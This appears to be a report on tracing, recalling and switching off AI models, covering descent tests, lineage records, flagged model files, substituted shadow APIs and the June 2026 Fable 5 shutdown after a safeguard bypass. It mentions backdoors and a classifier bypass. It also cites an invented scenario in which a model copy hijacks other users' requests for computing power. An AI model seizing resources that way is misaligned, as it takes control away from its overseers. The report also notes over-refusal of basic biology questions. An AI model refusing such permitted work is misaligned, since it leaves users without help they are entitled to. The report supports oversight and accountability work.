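Suppose the parent matches the suspect on a share *μ* of the prompts, and control number *i*, an unrelated model, matches it on a share *μᵢ*. The null hypothesis is that *μ* ≤ *μᵢ*, meaning the supposed parent is no more like the suspect than the unrelated model is. The test statistic is a *z*-score, the difference between the two shares divided by its standard deviation. The investigator can conclude that the suspect is a derivative only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control. A standard correction for multiple comparisons keeps the overall risk of mistaking chance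 for a real difference at 5% or less.

To take an invented example, suppose that unrelated models agree on 50% of 1,000 prompts, and that the suspect agrees with its suspected parent on 600. If the 50% figure is exact, chance alone would produce about 500 matches, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

The result is therefore (600 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 6.3 standard deviations from the expected value. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a result at least this extreme, called the *p*-value, is less than one in a billion.

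In practice, the investigator also has to measure the 50% by testing a control on the same number of prompts, which adds uncertainty. The *z*-score then falls to about 4.5, and the *p*-value rises to roughly one in 280,000. That is still strong evidence against coincidence, but it doesn't prove that one model was derived from the other. Two medical models might agree unusually often because their developers trained them on the same textbooks.

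Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. One collection had 10 original models and 100 derivatives, each with 1 to 4 billion weights. The other had 57 originals and 383 derivatives, each with under 1 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the models flagged as derivatives were derivatives (the test's precision), and the test flagged 80–90% of all the derivatives (its recall).

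Using more prompts found more derivatives but also caused more false accusations. In the collection of smaller models, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% and lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the test picks up fainter similarities, and some of these have causes other than descent. The 500 prompts on which the known models disagreed most did about as well as 3,000 random ones. Precision was close to 100% when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance instead of searching for the most likely one.

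Precision depends heavily on the controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% in the collection of larger models and below 10% in the other, which included many specialised models. An investigator who uses only general chatbots as controls for a coding model may mistake the normal resemblance between coding models for descent.

These results may not carry over to a real investigation, for two reasons. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 30 times as many. And the people who made the derivatives weren't trying to hide the models' origins, whereas a thief might.

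### Testing descent with the weights

An investigator with both models' weights can get much stronger evidence. Developers normally start training a new model from random numbers, which leave a lasting trace in its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this trace to test the null hypothesis that two models' weights are independent, as they would be if the models had started from separate sets of random numbers.

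Each layer of a model contains many small units, and their order is arbitrary. In two models trained separately, the unit most like number 7 in one could be anywhere in the other. Further training adjusts the units but leaves them in place, so in a derivative it will probably still be number 7. The test works as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models and measure how similar each unit in one is to each unit in the other.
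2. Pair the units off so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how closely the positions of the paired units agree. This test statistic, called Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 if every unit is paired with the one in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
4. Convert the correlation into a *p*-value and combine the *p*-values from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that shared the design of the 7-billion-weight Llama. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, even though one derivative, Llemma, had received further training equal to more than a third of Llama 2's original training. Many of the *p*-values for these pairs were below 10⁻³⁰⁷. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the *p*-values were spread between 0 and 1, as expected.

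A threshold of 5% would therefore give false alarms for about 5% of unrelated pairs. But the *p*-values for related pairs were so small that an investigator could set the threshold at one in a trillion and still detect them.

The method also helped trace the origin of Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral. The test showed that its weights were not independent of those of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Two other models of the same size showed no sign of a link to Llama 2, with *p*-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

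Comparing answers was much less reliable in the same study. By one standard measure, CodeLlama, which is derived from Llama 2, gave answers that differed more from Llama 2's than some independently trained models' answers did. Nikolić and colleagues reduce this problem by using controls, but their error rates show that it remains.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic weights test without changing the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. It pairs units in one model with units in the other twice, using two parts of each layer whose units must be in the same order, and then compares the two pairings. The test has no mathematical guarantee of its error rate, but it gave results close to zero for every related pair they tried. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the results were spread evenly between zero and one, as true *p*-values would be.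 The test also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Similar training doesn't seem to cause false matches in these tests. The researchers trained two near-identical models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four stages. The basic test found no link. The second test gave one fairly low p-value, 0.027, but four comparisons of unrelated models would produce at least one that low about 10% of the time.

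A distilled model also starts from its own random weights, so both tests classify it as independent. That may be the right result in a dispute over copied weights, but it is less helpful in a recall, because a model distilled from a harmful one may have learned the same harmful behavior. For merged models, Casper and colleagues point out that existing methods mostly assume a single parent, and that nobody has a good way to measure how much each parent contributed.

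### Screening two million models

A test that works well on one suspect can still perform badly in a search. Suppose that an investigator screens 2 million public models for derivatives of a recalled one, using a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of unrelated models. If nearly all of the models are unrelated, the number of false alarms will be about

2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000

If the site also holds 500 real derivatives and the test finds 90% of them, 450 of about 2,450 positive results will be correct, and more than four in five will be false accusations.

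Nikolić and colleagues measured a precision of 90–95% on collections in which a large share of the models were true derivatives. Precision would be lower in a search where true derivatives are rare, because false positives would make up more of the matches. Inspectors had the same difficulty when they tested for the last traces of StarLink corn.

On a public download site, investigators can solve this fairly easily by first running a test that takes little compute, then comparing the weights of the 2,450 models it flags and requiring an extremely small *p*-value. They can also start with models whose uploaders have named the parent. On hosted services, they can't check the weights, and a second test based on prompts may repeat the errors of the first, because unrelated models that agree after learning from the same data will keep agreeing when given more prompts.

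Monitoring a whole site is even harder. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the family relationships among models on Hugging Face with current methods would require comparing millions of pairs, and people may upload thousands of new models every day.

### A disputed family tree

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) led to a public dispute over whether the Chinese company Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen, a family of models made by its competitor Alibaba. As a simple natural fingerprint, the paper measured how widely the numbers varied in the four sets of weights in each layer that control which words the model pays attention to. It then compared Pangu's curve across layers with those of 13 other models, most of them Qwen models.

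Huawei's research laboratory rejected the accusation and said that it had developed and trained Pangu independently, not by further training another company's model.

A close match between two such curves is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of copying. Two unrelated models may have similar curves if the variation tends to rise or fall steadily from the first layer to the last, or if the models have similar designs and training methods. Thirteen comparison models are also too few to show how often models from unrelated developers match closely by chance.

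The weights test is better for settling such a dispute, because it gives a calculated false alarm rate instead of a resemblance that each side can interpret differently. Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so outsiders could examine them. But the two models differ in design, so outsiders would need the version of the test that works across designs, which has no guaranteed error rate. Huawei could also offer evidence, such as training records and versions of the model saved early in training.

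### Does a paid service run the model it names?

The name on a service is not reliable evidence of the model behind it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, then tested three of them, checking eight models on each.

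LLMmap detected a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases, or 46%. In three more, it detected the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official version. Two services selling GPT-5 gave answers that looked more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. To measure LLMmap's error rates, the researchers set up six services of their own, three of which secretly substituted another model. The tool wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions.

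At that rate, 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average, so errors in the tool are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches. But not all of the mismatches look like fraud. In two cases, the tool matched a service to a larger model than the one it advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and that substitution would not normally save the seller money. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof, and that their results do not establish what the sellers intended.

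A correct match can also be misleading. When the three services said they were running Gemini 2.5 Flash, they seemed to be. But their version scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own, and the researchers couldn't tell why. An investigator looking into bad medical advice from such a service could therefore identify the model correctly but blame the wrong company for the advice.

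Honest services also differ from one another. Each chooses its own standing instructions, the precision of its stored weights, and its temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. *CertClaim* points out that tests comparing a service with a single reference version may wrongly flag these choices as substitution. This problem seems manageable for small changes. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a slight change of temperature triggered an alarm only 8% of the time, barely more often than no change.

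Some sellers may swap in a different model for only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses a genuine copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer is. The auditor then adjusts for temperature, which affects all the answers, and counts those that still seem unusually unlikely. The prompts for one audit cost less than 16 cents.

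The test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest services. When a different model answered 10% of the prompts, the test raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such trial, it never raised an alarm when the old release answered 10% of the prompts, and it did so only 7% of the time when the old release answered 25%. This is a serious gap for recalls, because a service that ignored a recall would probably be running an older version of a model it was still entitled to sell. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it to check a service that claims to sell GPT-5.

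Even a correct identification may not lead to anyone who can act on it. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper.

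## Can a recall notice reach everyone who runs a copy?

A developer that discovers a fault in its open-weight model has no list of users to notify, unlike a carmaker, which can write to registered owners about faulty brakes. The developer has to find users through records that other people have kept. Those records can identify thousands of public projects, but rarely private users.

### Records that could carry a warning

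| Record | Who keeps it | If it is missing | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent tag | Whoever uploads a derivative; the hosting site displays it | A warning about the original misses the derivative and everything made from it | The warning goes to the wrong family of models |
| Signature on the files | The developer signs; the user checks | Users cannot tell the developer's files from altered ones | A thief with the developer's key can pass off other files as genuine |
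| AI bill of materials | The company that builds a product around the model | The company may not know that its product contains the model | The company ignores a warning that applies to it |
| Customer list | The developer, cloud host or reseller | The developer can only make a public announcement | The notice goes to someone who no longer runs the model |
| Agent identifier | The agent's operator attaches it; websites log it | People affected by the agent do not know whom to contact | They complain to the wrong company |

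Parent tags are the main public record of which models were derived from which. On Hugging Face, someone who uploads a derivative can add a tag that names its parent and says how they changed it. The site then shows the derivative in the parent's family tree. A tag is only the uploader's claim. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, which could make such claims checkable. Producing these proofs for a large model currently takes far too much computing.

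To sign a model, a developer calculates a hash for each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files came from the developer and that nobody has changed them. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that also uses a public log of signatures. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), whoever runs a model still has to set up the check by hand. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every change to a model also requires a new signature. The original developer's signature therefore can't be used to verify a derivative.

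A signature doesn't show whether the developer has since recalled the model, because the recalled files still pass the check. Signing may be more useful for the recall notice itself, since without a signature a competitor or prankster could send out a false one.

A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software, so a company can search it when it hears that one of them is faulty. The AI version adds models, training data and licences. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to write bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, all with more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every bill gave the model's name and version, the minimum a recall needs, but only 211 (0.22%) contained a meaningful description, and fewer than 10% included a safety assessment.

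Some of these gaps probably come from the tool. It recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although intended use is one of the main things a model card, the documentation page for a model, should describe. For a recall, the more serious gap is that no field in the study's results identifies the parent model. A company with such a bill could match a notice about the exact model it uses, but would miss one about that model's parent. *ES-Trace* (2026) notes that these tools commonly take their information from model cards, so they repeat the cards' omissions and errors.

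Customer lists work well where people have to sign in or pay. A developer that hosts a model can email every account holder, but not the shoppers who use a customer's chatbot or the people who buy access from an unofficial reseller. A developer can also ask people to register before they download weights. This gives it a list of the first recipients, much as Aventis had signed agreements with StarLink growers, but the list becomes incomplete once a recipient passes on a copy.

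An agent identifier is a label that an AI agent sends with its requests to a website, naming its operator and perhaps its model. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an identifier could have shown at once that the agent involved was OpenAI's. Identifiers could also let websites refuse agents that run a recalled model. But an operator can leave the label off or copy someone else's, so websites would need signed identifiers and a reason to turn away agents without them.

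### How much of the family tree is on record

In three studies, roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face had a recorded parent or other relative. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the share that names a parent at under 30%. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found parent tags on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%). Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, searched other fields as well as the parent tag, and in February 2026 they could place 750,495 of 2,556,240 models (29%) in a family.

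Some of the other 70% are originals, including small models that people train from scratch, and nobody knows how many are derivatives with no parent tag. Existing tags are also unreliable. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) had to discard parent entries that gave only a generic name or a folder on the uploader's own computer. When a merged model listed several parents, the paper kept only the most downloaded one. That makes sense for counting models, but a recall would have to trace every parent.

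*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues, which found that 96% of 1.82 million models had at least one important entry missing or wrong. That figure covers other entries as well as the parent tag.

A single missing tag can hide a model and everything descended from it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) shows the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct children had children of their own, so the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two, and most of them from just one. If the person who uploaded that one had left out the tag naming its parent, a notice about Granite 3.1 would have missed most of the family.

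Warnings also tend to be lost when a model is adapted. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A developer could use the licence to require people to act on recall notices, but that requirement may be lost too, because the licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs they examined, often to a more permissive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires people to pass on its terms with any derivative, yet when a derivative of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often one without that condition.

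Wei and colleagues found that most models have few or no recorded derivatives, while a small number have a great many. Most recalls are therefore easier, because a fault in an ordinary model affects few public descendants. Recalling a popular model is a much bigger job, since Horwitz and colleagues count about 17,500 models in the group around Mistral-7B alone, but popular models also attract more careful record-keeping. *Model Maps* (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 well-known model families by hand from their developers' technical reports, which nobody could do for 2 million models. Comparing weights can fill in some missing links, but only for models that investigators can download.

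### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

Hugging Face already warns users about model files that could harm the computer that opens them, by displaying the results of security scans by the company Protect AI. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked for places where people were using the 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026.

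Most of the closely examined flags concern how a file loads. Many older model files use pickle, a format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Opening such a file makes the computer carry out the instructions, which could steal passwords or install a virus. Other flags cover unsafe operations while the model is running, and backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. These flags don't measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. A harmless program for sorting film reviews may get a flag, and a model that gives good instructions for making a nerve agent may get none if its file is safe to open.

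The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for the exact name of each flagged model and downloaded every file that contained a match. They then checked whether the projects containing those files also produced software packages. On Hugging Face, they used parent tags to find derivatives of the flagged models and searched the code of Spaces, apps that people can try on the site.

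| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), named 21,313 times in 5,040 projects |
| Software packages | 185 packages from 111 projects, which name 68 flagged models |
| Derivatives | 419, made from 136 flagged models |
| Apps on Hugging Face | 1,239, which name 657 flagged models |

These figures undercount total use. The search missed private code, other sites, renamed copies, and programs that assemble the model's name only when they run. The count of derivatives depends on parent tags, so it leaves out any derivative whose maker didn't add one.

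The figures also overstate how many people are in danger, because a name in a file doesn't prove that anybody runs the model. The most frequently named model, with 976 mentions in 350 projects, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated testing. An entry in a security tool's list of files to block would also have counted as a mention. The scanner can be wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues say their results do not establish that anyone has exploited these files.

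The researchers looked more closely at a smaller set of Python programs, excluding tests, and found 553 places where the code would load a flagged file in a way that exposed it to the flagged problem, with the safeguard missing or switched off. None of the common patterns in the code included a check of where the model came from or whether its file had changed. These cases are better evidence of real exposure than the 21,313 mentions, though the researchers read the programs without running them.

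The study doesn't show whether these programmers had seen the warnings. Many may not have, because the warning is on the model's web page, and a program that downloads the model automatically doesn't show that page.

File faults don't closely follow the links between parent models and their derivatives. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent. Of the 419 derivatives of flagged models, 43 were flagged themselves. Scanners had not checked all the others, so some of those may also be faulty, but others are probably safe because their makers saved them in a different format.

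### Tracing one classifier

Nguyen and colleagues followed one flagged model in detail, a small classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative. People had downloaded it more than 655,000 times, and its file could run hidden instructions when opened. Suppose its maker wanted to warn everyone who uses it.

The maker of the classifier could start with GitHub, where the classifier's name appears 594 times in 449 projects. Most of these projects have a public page where anyone can report a problem. The maker could then turn to the 24 derivatives on Hugging Face, which have 11,925 downloads between them. Only four use SafeTensors, a newer format that stores numbers without instructions, and the other 20 kept the old format. Scanners had not checked most of the derivatives. Hugging Face could also contact the people behind 82 apps that use the classifier.

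The total is at most 555 projects, derivatives and apps, few enough for one person to contact within a week or two. The people who use them are harder to trace. Five of the GitHub projects publish ready-to-run packages containing the classifier. One of these projects is Activepieces, a program for automating office work. A business that installed Activepieces may never have heard of the classifier, so it would depend on the program's developers to pass on the warning.

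The 555 public contacts also account for an unknown share of the downloads. If each had downloaded the classifier 100 times, they would account for 55,500 of the 655,000 downloads, or about 8%. The true share could be much higher, because automated systems may download the same file thousands of times. But no public record links the remaining downloads to anyone the maker could contact.

This case was also easy because the maker could offer a replacement. Saving the same weights as SafeTensors removes the hidden instructions without changing the classifier's answers. If the fault had been in the model's behaviour, changing the format would not have helped, and all 24 derivatives might have inherited the fault.

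### A register of faulty models

Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable vulnerability records for AI models, which would in effect be a public register of faulty ones. Software already has something similar, and it works in three steps:

1. Someone publishes an advisory that names a faulty package and the affected versions.
2. Each project keeps a file listing the exact version of every package it uses.
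3. A tool such as GitHub's Dependabot compares the two and alerts the project's maintainers, often with a link to a corrected version.

For models, the second and third steps are mostly missing. Nguyen and colleagues found no established way to tie a model's name in a program to a verified hash, and no alert when a program loads a model with a known fault. They suggest putting warnings into the functions that programs use to download models. This is practical because many popular AI tools rely on the same few Hugging Face functions. A warning there could reach the programmer, or stop the download until someone approved it, even if nobody visited the model's page.

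A register would probably work well for faulty files. It could automatically alert most of the 5,040 GitHub projects, along with the apps on Hugging Face, and companies could check it against their bills of materials. This would take little work compared with tracing each project by hand. Alerts wouldn't guarantee action, since people also keep using software packages with known faults, often because those packages are familiar and convenient.

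The comparison with software is weaker for harmful behaviour. A program either contains the faulty lines of code or it doesn't, but further training may remove a model's fault, leave it unchanged or make it worse. If the register flagged every descendant of a faulty model, it would flag some of them wrongly, and people might learn to ignore it. If it listed only tested models, it would miss most of the descendants. The best compromise may be to mark untested descendants as "possibly affected" and test the most popular ones first. Only about 98,000 of the nearly 3 million models that Erfan and colleagues counted had more than 100 downloads, so testers could leave most of the site's models until later.

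A software advisory also usually comes with a fix, but there may be no corrected version of a model that helps people make weapons, and criminals would learn from a public entry which model to look for. The register could describe such faults vaguely, but then a hospital or bank would find it harder to judge whether it needed to stop using the model.

### Users a notice would miss

Some private users could still check for themselves. A hospital that runs R1 offline will not receive an automatic alert, but its staff could bring in a copy of the register on a disk and compare it with the hashes of their own files. This would also keep the hospital's name off any list of users. The check works only if someone at the hospital is responsible for doing it and the register includes the hospital's version of the model.

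In practice, a recall notice won't reach some users, and others may ignore it. A hobbyist who renamed a downloaded file two years ago may not know which model it is. A company that distilled a recalled model has a new model with no tag identifying the original. Customers of a small website that runs a recalled model depend on its owner to act. Someone running a stolen model, or one they altered to remove its safeguards, may read the notice and keep using the model.

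Horwitz and colleagues believe that companies and laboratories privately hold many more models than public sites do. If so, even a perfect map of Hugging Face would cover only a minority of the world's models, though it would include many of the originals from which the private ones were derived.

Toh and Jain propose dealing with part of this problem before release. People would have to register and prove their identity to get some of the more capable models. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable ones, and they could not download the weights. A developer would then know whom to notify. However, researchers and small companies would lose some privacy and independence, and the rule would not help with models that anyone can already download.

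## How quickly and completely can a company switch off a model it hosts?

A company that hosts a model can cut off its users without finding them first. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer within about five hours of receiving a US government order. The government had never before forced a company to withdraw an AI model in wide public use.

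### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest hacking models to find and fix software flaws.

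By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem that day on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

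| When (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells officials about the flaw |
| 12 June, 1pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down |
| 12 June, 5:21pm | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, 9:26pm | Amazon's cloud business announces that it is revoking access |
| 12 June, about 10pm | Users have lost access |
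| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The technical work of switching off the models therefore took at most about four and a half hours. It may have taken much less, because Anthropic was still arguing with officials that evening. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day, but OpenAI had to move every user to another version. Anthropic's older models were already running alongside the new ones.

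### Why everyone lost access

The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It didn't require Anthropic to shut the models down. American export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export even if that person lives in the United States.

To block only the users the order covered, Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, which it couldn't reliably check from an email address and a payment card. A business customer might have employees from twenty countries using one account, or might have built Fable 5 into an app for the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, which took effect at once, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

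Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations, and some of them kept access after the shutdown. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* names two, the networking company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to join Glasswing, learned that it would not get access after all. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep the preview.

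Parts of America's National Security Agency (NSA) also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although one source thought the agency might still have earlier versions under previous agreements.

### How serious was the flaw?

Lutnick's letter said the government was concerned about the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with the company, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House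 to shut down*.

Anthropic objected that the flaw was narrow. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software weaknesses that were already known. It later tested eight other models on the same material. Several less capable ones found the same weaknesses, and all eight, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own weaker models, could produce the one example of an attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who had criticised developers' slow detection of test break-ins, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

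Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but its tests are specific enough for others to repeat, and they make it likely that this bypass gave attackers little help. The tests do less to address the government's wider worry. An official told Axios that other models had not reached Mythos's level of ability. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability through Fable 5, so even a harmless bypass could be a sign that someone would find a worse one. Anthropic itself expected people to eventually find ways to defeat a model's safeguards much more broadly.

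The two sides also disagree about Friday's negotiations. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic said that officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Both accounts may be accurate. Anthropic evidently had a chance to pause the model voluntarily, but may not have known enough to judge whether it should.

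### Cloud partners and customers

Anthropic could switch off its own apps and API directly, but many customers reached Fable 5 through other companies. Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a copy of the notice on the outage-tracking site Pingoru (*Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub (2026) announced the same day that it had suspended the model throughout Copilot, its programming assistant. Google's and Microsoft's cloud customers also had to wait for Anthropic to restore the model after the order ended.

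The partners acted quickly, but a federal order gave them a strong reason to. A partner might be slower to withdraw a popular model if the developer alone had doubts about its safety.

An ordinary retirement gives customers much more time. On 31 July, GitHub (2026) announced that it would remove six older models from Copilot on 1 September, and named a replacement for each. Fable 5's users had a few hours at most, but Anthropic's older models still worked, and few businesses are likely to have depended on a model that had been available for three days. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judged the immediate impact limited for this reason. GitHub had also left Fable 5 off by default for Copilot's business customers, who had to turn it on themselves.

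Security teams complained most. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and cybersecurity executives wrote to the government, saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, but his complaint was about Britain's lost technological leadership rather than harm to patients.

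### What changed before the models came back

Talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The roughly 100 American organisations that regained access all help run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days offline.

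Anthropic trained a new classifier to address the reported flaw and says it blocks the method in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic warned that this would affect routine programming, and within days some users complained that Fable 5 would no longer answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. After the recall, customers got a more restricted version of the product, and some of their work went to a weaker model.

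Under the government's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with officials on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

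### Measures short of a shutdown

Switching a model off for everyone is the bluntest of the measures a host can take. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts these measures into five groups. The examples in the last column come from later events, except the hourly limit, which comes from one of the report's invented scenarios.

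| Measure | What the host can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block particular people, or admit only approved ones | Mythos 5 returns to about 100 organisations |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or connected apps | A developer restores an hourly limit after people misuse AI agents |
| Limit abilities | Filter answers, stop customers fine-tuning the model, or make it handle less text at once | Fable 5's new classifier |
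| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or stop the model browsing the web or operating other software | Anthropic's ban on using Claude in autonomous weapons |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its computers, delete it, or forbid its return without independent review | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June |

A host can combine these measures. In the scenario with the hourly limit, journalists discover that people are using a company's AI agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the limit for most customers but exempts emergency services and energy companies, which use the model for narrow purposes. It then spends several months identifying the culprits and adding safeguards before lifting the limit.

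Before June, Anthropic had already cut off one customer's access to a model without cutting off anyone else's. Several weeks before the shutdown, the government asked it to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and it quickly did so, according to a source who spoke to Herrera and Nolan.

An approved list works well against misuse by strangers, but not when the model itself is faulty. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with another invented case, in which about 15% of a model's answers become irrelevant to the questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who keep getting irrelevant answers. Staff find that all the irrelevant answers concern biology and shut the model down completely. They later learn that one copy of the model, which a user had told to develop an antiviral drug, had been hijacking other people's requests to get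 more computing power.

The new classifier suggests that a lesser measure than switching off Fable 5 would have been enough if the bypass was the only problem, but Anthropic took more than two weeks to develop the classifier and agree terms with the government. In the meantime, it could perhaps have made its existing classifiers block many more security questions, though this would have annoyed programmers. That would have addressed the problem Amazon reported, but it would not have satisfied an order defined by nationality. To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed a list of verified users before the order arrived.

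### Deciding in advance

Most of the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues recommend consists of making decisions before an emergency:

- The developer works out what could go wrong and which signs should trigger each measure. Evidence that someone is designing a dangerous virus with the model, for instance, might limit it to approved users while everyone else gets the previous version.
- It names the people who may act, including at night. In the antiviral case, the chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows a written plan and shuts the model down without waiting.
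- It writes these measures into contracts, so that withdrawing a dangerous model does not breach a promise to keep the service running. Partners that hold the weights have to agree to carry out its decisions.
- It sorts customers by how much they could lose, so that staff can warn a mental health service before they email ordinary subscribers.
- It trains staff on the plan and updates it as people and models change.

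It is hard to decide how easily a shutdown should be triggered. Automatic rules can act within seconds, as circuit breakers do on stock exchanges, but an overly sensitive rule will shut down a harmless model, and staff who get constant false alarms may start to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering answers, and a high one for a shutdown. This is sensible because a mistaken shutdown could stop a hospital's software, whereas mistaken filtering would only annoy some users briefly.

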